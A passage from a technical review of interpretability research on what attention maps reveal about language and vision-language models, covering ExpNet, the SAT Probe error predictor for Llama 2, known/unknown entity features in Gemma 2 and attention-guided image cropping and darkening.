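An attention map accurately describes one head's mixing proportions. Pascual and colleagues used maps this way and found that, in English, German and Arabic, heads in BERT's early layers attend mostly to earlier words and heads in its later layers attend mostly to later words. This finding is about positions and doesn't depend on what the hidden states at those positions contain.

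Low weights often support firmer conclusions than high ones. If a head gives "gold" a weight of 0.001, and no value vector is longer than 10, then "gold" adds at most 0.01 to the head's weighted sum. A high weight doesn't guarantee a large contribution, because the value vector could be close to zero. The conclusion about a low weight applies only to the direct connection in that head, and a low average across heads doesn't support the same conclusion.

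Attention maps are also useful for choosing what to test. Lee and colleagues used attention to pick the heads whose keys they then altered. Lei and Cooper's map could similarly be used to choose the layers at which to intervene on the element and the attribute.

Mihaila's method, ExpNet, uses attention to predict which words people would consider important. For each token, it takes the attention weights to and from a special summary position in each of the 12 heads of BERT's last layer, 24 weights in all. A small neural network turns these into an importance score. The network learns from texts in which people marked the words that justify the correct label, except in two datasets, where Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked them.

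Mihaila trained ExpNet on two tasks at a time and tested it on the third. The table gives F1 scores for agreement with the words human annotators marked.

| Method | Sentiment | Grammar | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Average attention in the last layer | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Attention rollout | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.356 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

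ExpNet did best on all three tasks, so attention weights contain information about which words people find relevant, even on a new task. The grammar comparison is less convincing than it looks. All twelve other methods scored nearly the same on that task, between 0.323 and 0.356, which is below random choice. Each had to mark a fixed number of words, 15 in the grammar task, while ExpNet could decide how many to mark, which may explain part of the gap. The lower end of ExpNet's margin of error is 0.389, almost the same as random choice.

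These scores measure whether an explanation is plausible, in Wiegreffe and Pinter's terms. ExpNet was trained to match people's judgements, using only texts that BERT had classified correctly. If BERT recognised hate speech from an irrelevant punctuation habit, ExpNet could still highlight the insults and score highly.

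## Does attention to key tokens change when the model lacks the knowledge?

In experiments on factual recall, attention to key tokens does change when the model lacks the knowledge. Llama 2 drew more on a basketball player's name when it gave the right year of birth than when it gave a wrong one. Lei and Cooper's explanation predicts such a difference, but so does the simpler idea that models attend more to names they have often seen. A later experiment separated the two explanations by making models treat a name as familiar or unfamiliar without changing the name. Studies of models that answer questions about images, however, found strong attention to the right part of the image even when the answer was wrong.

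### Attention and accuracy in Llama 2

In *Attention Satisfies*, Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023) tested the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2 on more than 40,000 prompts. They treat a question as a set of constraints on the answer. In "Tell me the year the basketball player Michael Jordan was born in", the constraint is the player's name, so its tokens are key tokens. Seven of their ten datasets have one constraint per question. The other three have two, as in a question asking for a book by a given author from a given period.

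For each head, they measured attention from the last position of the prompt to the constraint. If a name had several tokens, they used the highest value among those tokens, because the last token is not always the important one. In "Kelly Oubre Jr.", most of the attention goes to "Oubre" and very little to "Jr."

They then sorted the questions about birth years by the total contribution of the player's name to the last position across all layers. Accuracy rose with this contribution. Similarly, on questions where the name contributed relatively more in the larger of two models, often only the larger model answered correctly.

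"Contribution" here means the length of the weighted value vector. A familiar name could contribute more without receiving more attention, so this result alone does not show that the attention map changes.

### Predicting errors from attention weights

A second experiment used the weights alone. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which they call SAT Probe, to predict whether an answer would be correct:

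P(correct) = σ(Σ wₗₕ Aₗₕ + b)

Aₗₕ is the attention weight on the constraint in head h of layer l, the coefficients wₗₕ and b are learned, and σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The 7B model has 32 layers of 32 heads, which gives 1,024 attention weights per question, and the 70B model has 5,120.

They compared this probe with two other predictors. The first, confidence, is the probability the model assigns to its own answer. The second, popularity, is the number of site links on the entity's page in Wikidata, a public database. The table shows the AUROC results for the 70B model. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.50.

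| Question | Model's accuracy | Attention | Confidence | Popularity | Attention and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's year of birth | 66% | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Football team's founding year | 38% | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Film's director | 86% | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Song's performer | 44% | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Person's mother tongue | 46% | 0.98 | 0.82 | – | 0.97 |
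| Person's citizenship | 69% | 0.78 | 0.58 | – | 0.70 |
| Location of headquarters | 66% | 0.74 | 0.74 | – | 0.77 |

Attention weights clearly contain information about errors, though confidence predicted them better on four of the seven datasets. On birth years, 34% of the model's answers were wrong. The error rate was 73% in the fifth of answers that the attention probe rated lowest and 6% in the fifth it rated highest. When answers were ranked by confidence instead, these rates were 88% and 1%.

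The coefficients can be negative, so a high score means that attention differs between right and wrong answers, but not that it is stronger for right ones. On mother tongues, where the score was 0.98, a probe could score well by recognising the type of name from which heads attend to it, if the model usually got French speakers right and Russian speakers wrong.

In the 7B and 13B models, the probe did about as well on average with only the first half of the layers as with all of them. The difference between right and wrong answers is thus detectable by the middle layers, where Lei and Cooper saw attention to key tokens rise. In the 70B model, the later layers added some information.

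Attention is also related to success on tasks that do not require obscure facts. In one dataset, the models had to produce a word with a given first and last letter. The probe used attention to the first letter to predict whether the model's word would start with it, with an AUROC of 0.85, 0.93 and 0.88 in the three models. The models probably did not fail because they lacked knowledge about the letter. Weak attention may sometimes mean that a model is not using part of the question, regardless of what knowledge it has encoded.

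### How much of this is popularity?

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also found that attention weights predict how popular an entity is. They trained a regression on half of a set of 4,022 basketball players with at least 15 site links and tested it on the other half. The rank correlation between predicted and actual popularity was at least 0.65 in all three models. Since the models were also more accurate about popular players, popularity alone could explain the link between attention and accuracy.

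Suppose a model gives common names an attention weight of 0.30 and rare names 0.10, whether or not it has encoded the answer. It has encoded the answer for 80 of 100 common names and 20 of 100 rare ones.

| | Common names | Rare names | Average attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer known | 80 at 0.30 | 20 at 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Answer not known | 20 at 0.30 | 80 at 0.10 | 0.14 |

Names for which the model knows the answer get almost twice as much attention on average, but knowledge makes no difference among common names or among rare ones. To separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of how common a name is, a study has to compare right and wrong answers about equally common names.

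For directors and performers, attention predicted errors much better than the popularity baseline did, so it reflects more than the number of site links. For football teams, the two did about equally well in the 70B model. When a single attention probe was trained on all seven single-constraint datasets, its score for football teams fell to 0.71, below the 0.76 for popularity.

Site links are a rough substitute for how often the training text mentions an entity, and a better measure might explain more. The combined predictor uses attention and confidence but not popularity, so it does not show how much attention would add once popularity is accounted for.

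Frequency and knowledge overlap as explanations, because a model learns more about things its training text mentions often. But frequency could also affect attention independently of what the model knows, for instance if the model joins the pieces of a common name more reliably. Separating these possibilities requires an intervention.

### Features for known and unknown entities

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a signal inside the model that marks an entity as known. They tested Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about roughly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and excluded the rest.

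Using sparse autoencoders, they split the hidden state at the last token of each name into features. They scored each feature by how much more often it was active on one group than on the other:

score = share of known entities with the feature active − share of unknown entities with the feature active

For features of unknown entities, the subtraction is reversed. The features that best separated known from unknown entities across all four entity types were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. The model's best "known" feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and the song "Yellow Submarine", while its best "unknown" feature is active on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

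The researchers also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The "unknown" feature was active on 53% to 76% of them, depending on the model, and the "known" feature on 6% to 22%.

The features are unlikely to be responding to surprising tokens, such as "Turquoise" in place of "Yellow" before "Submarine", because their correlation with the predictability of the current token in ordinary web text was never above 0.07. They could still be responding to how often an entity appears in text. The known entities were probably more popular on average than the unknown ones, and a song title can be rare even when its words are predictable.

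### Changing recognition without changing the name

Some heads in the later layers copy an entity's attributes to the final position. In Gemma 2 2B, two of these heads attended more from the final position to the name when the entity was known. To find out whether the features cause this difference, Ferrando and colleagues added a feature's direction d to the hidden state h at the name's last token:

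h′ = h + α d

Adding the "unknown" direction, scaled by α, to a known name reduced attention to that name. Adding the "known" direction to an unknown name, scaled the same way, increased attention to it. The effect was strongest in the heads that copy attributes.

Any large change to a hidden state might disturb attention, so they used 100 prompts to compare each entity feature with ten random features of the same strength from the same layer. The table shows the number of comparisons, out of ten, in which the entity feature had a significantly larger effect in the expected direction, averaged over the later heads.

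| Model | "Known" feature raises attention | "Unknown" feature lowers attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 10 |

The exception is the top "unknown" feature in the 9B model. The second-best one passed nine of the ten comparisons.

This is stronger evidence than the correlation in Llama 2 because the prompt stays the same. The intervention does not change how common the name is in the training text, so frequency cannot explain why attention changed. Something encoded at the key token must affect how much attention the token receives later, as the preprint's explanation requires.

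The directions used in the intervention, however, encode whether the model recognizes a name, not facts about the person. Adding the "known" direction to an invented player's name draws attention to the name without supplying a place of birth. The chat version of Gemma 2 2B declined to answer a question about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown, but made up an answer after researchers added the "known" direction. Adding the "unknown" direction led the model to refuse a question about a famous player.

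Models usually know facts about the names they recognize, which would explain why attention predicts accuracy. But the heads seem to respond at least partly to a sign that facts are available, not only to the facts themselves. Frequency may still matter at an earlier stage, since a model probably learns in training which names usually come with facts it can recall.

The experiment doesn't show how the features affect attention. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that the features change the name's key vectors. But the altered hidden state also changes the value vectors, and once any head has copied some of that information to the final position, the queries there can change too. Measuring attention again with the original queries held fixed would isolate the effect of the keys.

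### Detecting errors from hidden states

If hidden states encode recognition, an error detector might work better by reading them than by inferring recognition from attention. Ferrando and colleagues tested such a detector on the 18-layer chat version of Gemma 2B. They left out questions the model refused to answer and searched layer 13 for features that differed between correct and wrong answers. They read the features from a marker token after the question, before the model began its answer.

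The best feature had an AUROC of 0.73 on new questions. In ordinary text, it is active in passages about missing information, such as a report of a fire whose cause is still under investigation.

This score is lower than most of SAT Probe's scores in the table, but the results are not comparable. The models and questions differ, SAT Probe's data did not exclude refusals in the same way, and SAT Probe uses thousands of attention weights where this detector uses a single feature. A fair test would train both kinds of detector on the same answers from the same model.

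Whether attention weights help a detector also depends on which hidden states it can read. A head computes its attention weights from hidden states, so a sufficiently flexible detector that read every position at every layer could compute the weights too. A linear probe at a single position generally could not, so attention weights might add useful information.

### The right region and the wrong answer

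A vision-language model splits an image into patches and converts them into vectors, which a language model receives alongside the tokens of the question, so its attention maps show which parts of the image it uses. Human annotators can mark the part that contains the answer, which lets researchers check whether the model attends to it.

Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, did this for BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL, using 4,370 questions from TextVQA, a dataset about writing in photographs. To discount patches that attract attention regardless of the question, they divided the attention for each question by the attention for a general request to describe the image. They then compared the total inside the annotators' box with the average for boxes of the same size elsewhere in the image.

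In most layers of all four models, the correct box received clearly more attention than the average box. The difference was about as large when the model answered incorrectly as when it answered correctly. In Llama 2, by contrast, wrong answers tended to come with weak attention.

Many errors were related to the size of the writing. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the box covered less than 0.5% of the image (small) or at least 5% (large). In the cropped condition, the model also received an enlarged view of the area around the box.

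| Model | Small | Small, cropped | Large | Large, cropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 12.1 | 55.8 | 36.3 | 45.7 |
| InstructBLIP | 21.8 | 69.6 | 45.3 | 53.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.4 | 70.0 | 50.7 | 57.0 |
| Qwen-VL | 56.4 | 70.4 | 68.6 | 71.1 |

LLaVA-1.5 divides an image into 576 patches, so a small box covers the area of fewer than three patches. The vectors for those patches may encode that a sign has writing on it without encoding all the letters. In one example, BLIP-2 answered "ama" when the word on the sign was "moma". If so, the models attend strongly to the right place even though its hidden states do not contain the full answer. Strong attention is then not evidence that the answer is already encoded there, although the hidden states must encode something that identifies the place as relevant.

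The maps were accurate enough to improve the model's answers. When Zhang and colleagues used LLaVA-1.5's own attention to choose which part of the image to enlarge, the model's accuracy rose from 47.8% to 55.2% on TextVQA and from 42.4% to 62.3% on V*, a test with very large images.

### When the answer was visible all along

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Seeing but Not Believing* that vision-language models can make mistakes even when they have perceived the evidence. In the 32-layer LLaVA-1.5 7B, the early layers attended mainly to the question. Layers 6–11 gave the image little attention, while layers around 16–26 focused on a few image regions that matched the evidence. This focus appeared in later layers than the rise in attention to content words that *LayerCake* found in layers 5–16 of Llama 2.

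Liu and colleagues used a dataset in which people had marked the evidence for each answer, and compared attention to the marked patches with attention to the rest of the image. Across several families of models, the deeper layers gave more attention to the evidence, even for questions the model got wrong. Attention picked out the evidence better in some models than in others. For the second half of the layers, the AUROC was 0.80 in Qwen2.5-VL 7B and 0.68 in Gemma 3 27B.

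They then tested whether the models could make better use of what they attended to. For each model, they chose the 10% of layers whose attention best matched the marked evidence in a small sample. They averaged the attention in those layers, smoothed the result and used it to darken the parts of the image that had received little attention. For comparison, they also just told the models to attend to the visual evidence. The table gives the average percentage of exactly correct answers on four tasks.

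| Model | Original | With the instruction | With darkening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 73.4 | 73.9 | 78.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 69.3 | 69.0 | 75.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.6 | 56.0 | 61.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 69.3 | 70.2 | 75.3 |

LLaVA-NeXT 7B had the largest average gain in exactly correct answers, 11.1 points, but this is weaker evidence because Liu and colleagues used attention maps from Qwen2.5-VL. Extracting attention from LLaVA-NeXT itself caused memory problems. The gain shows that highlighting the evidence helps LLaVA-NeXT, but not that LLaVA-NeXT had located it.

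Darkening the area around part of an image adds no detail, unlike enlarging that part. The improvement therefore suggests that the models had often received enough information to answer and failed at a later step. This isn't proof, because the image encoder combines information from different patches, so darkening the surroundings can also change the vectors for the bright area.

Liu and colleagues suggest that associations learned from text can override the image. In one of their examples, a model given an image containing the word "logitech" answered "nano receiver", which was not in the image. The two terms probably often occur together in its training text. This stored association seems to have caused the error, even though the model attended to the right part of the image.

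### Facts in a text that the model fails to use

Language models can make similar mistakes with written documents. Liu and colleagues cite several studies in which models answered incorrectly even though the retrieved passages contained the necessary facts, particularly when there was also a lot of irrelevant text. The model may have attended to the right sentence and failed to use it, or it may have attended to a different one. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish these causes, so a test would have to measure attention to the relevant sentence separately for right and wrong answers.

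An attention-based detector can use weak attention to a name as a sign that the model does not recognise it. But if the model recognises the name and lacks the particular fact, the detector may miss the error because attention can still be strong, as it was for the invented player after the "known" direction was added. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also found errors in Llama 2 despite attention to the constraint. A model that recognises magnesium but has its electronegativity wrong might therefore attend to "magnesium" just as strongly as one that has it right.
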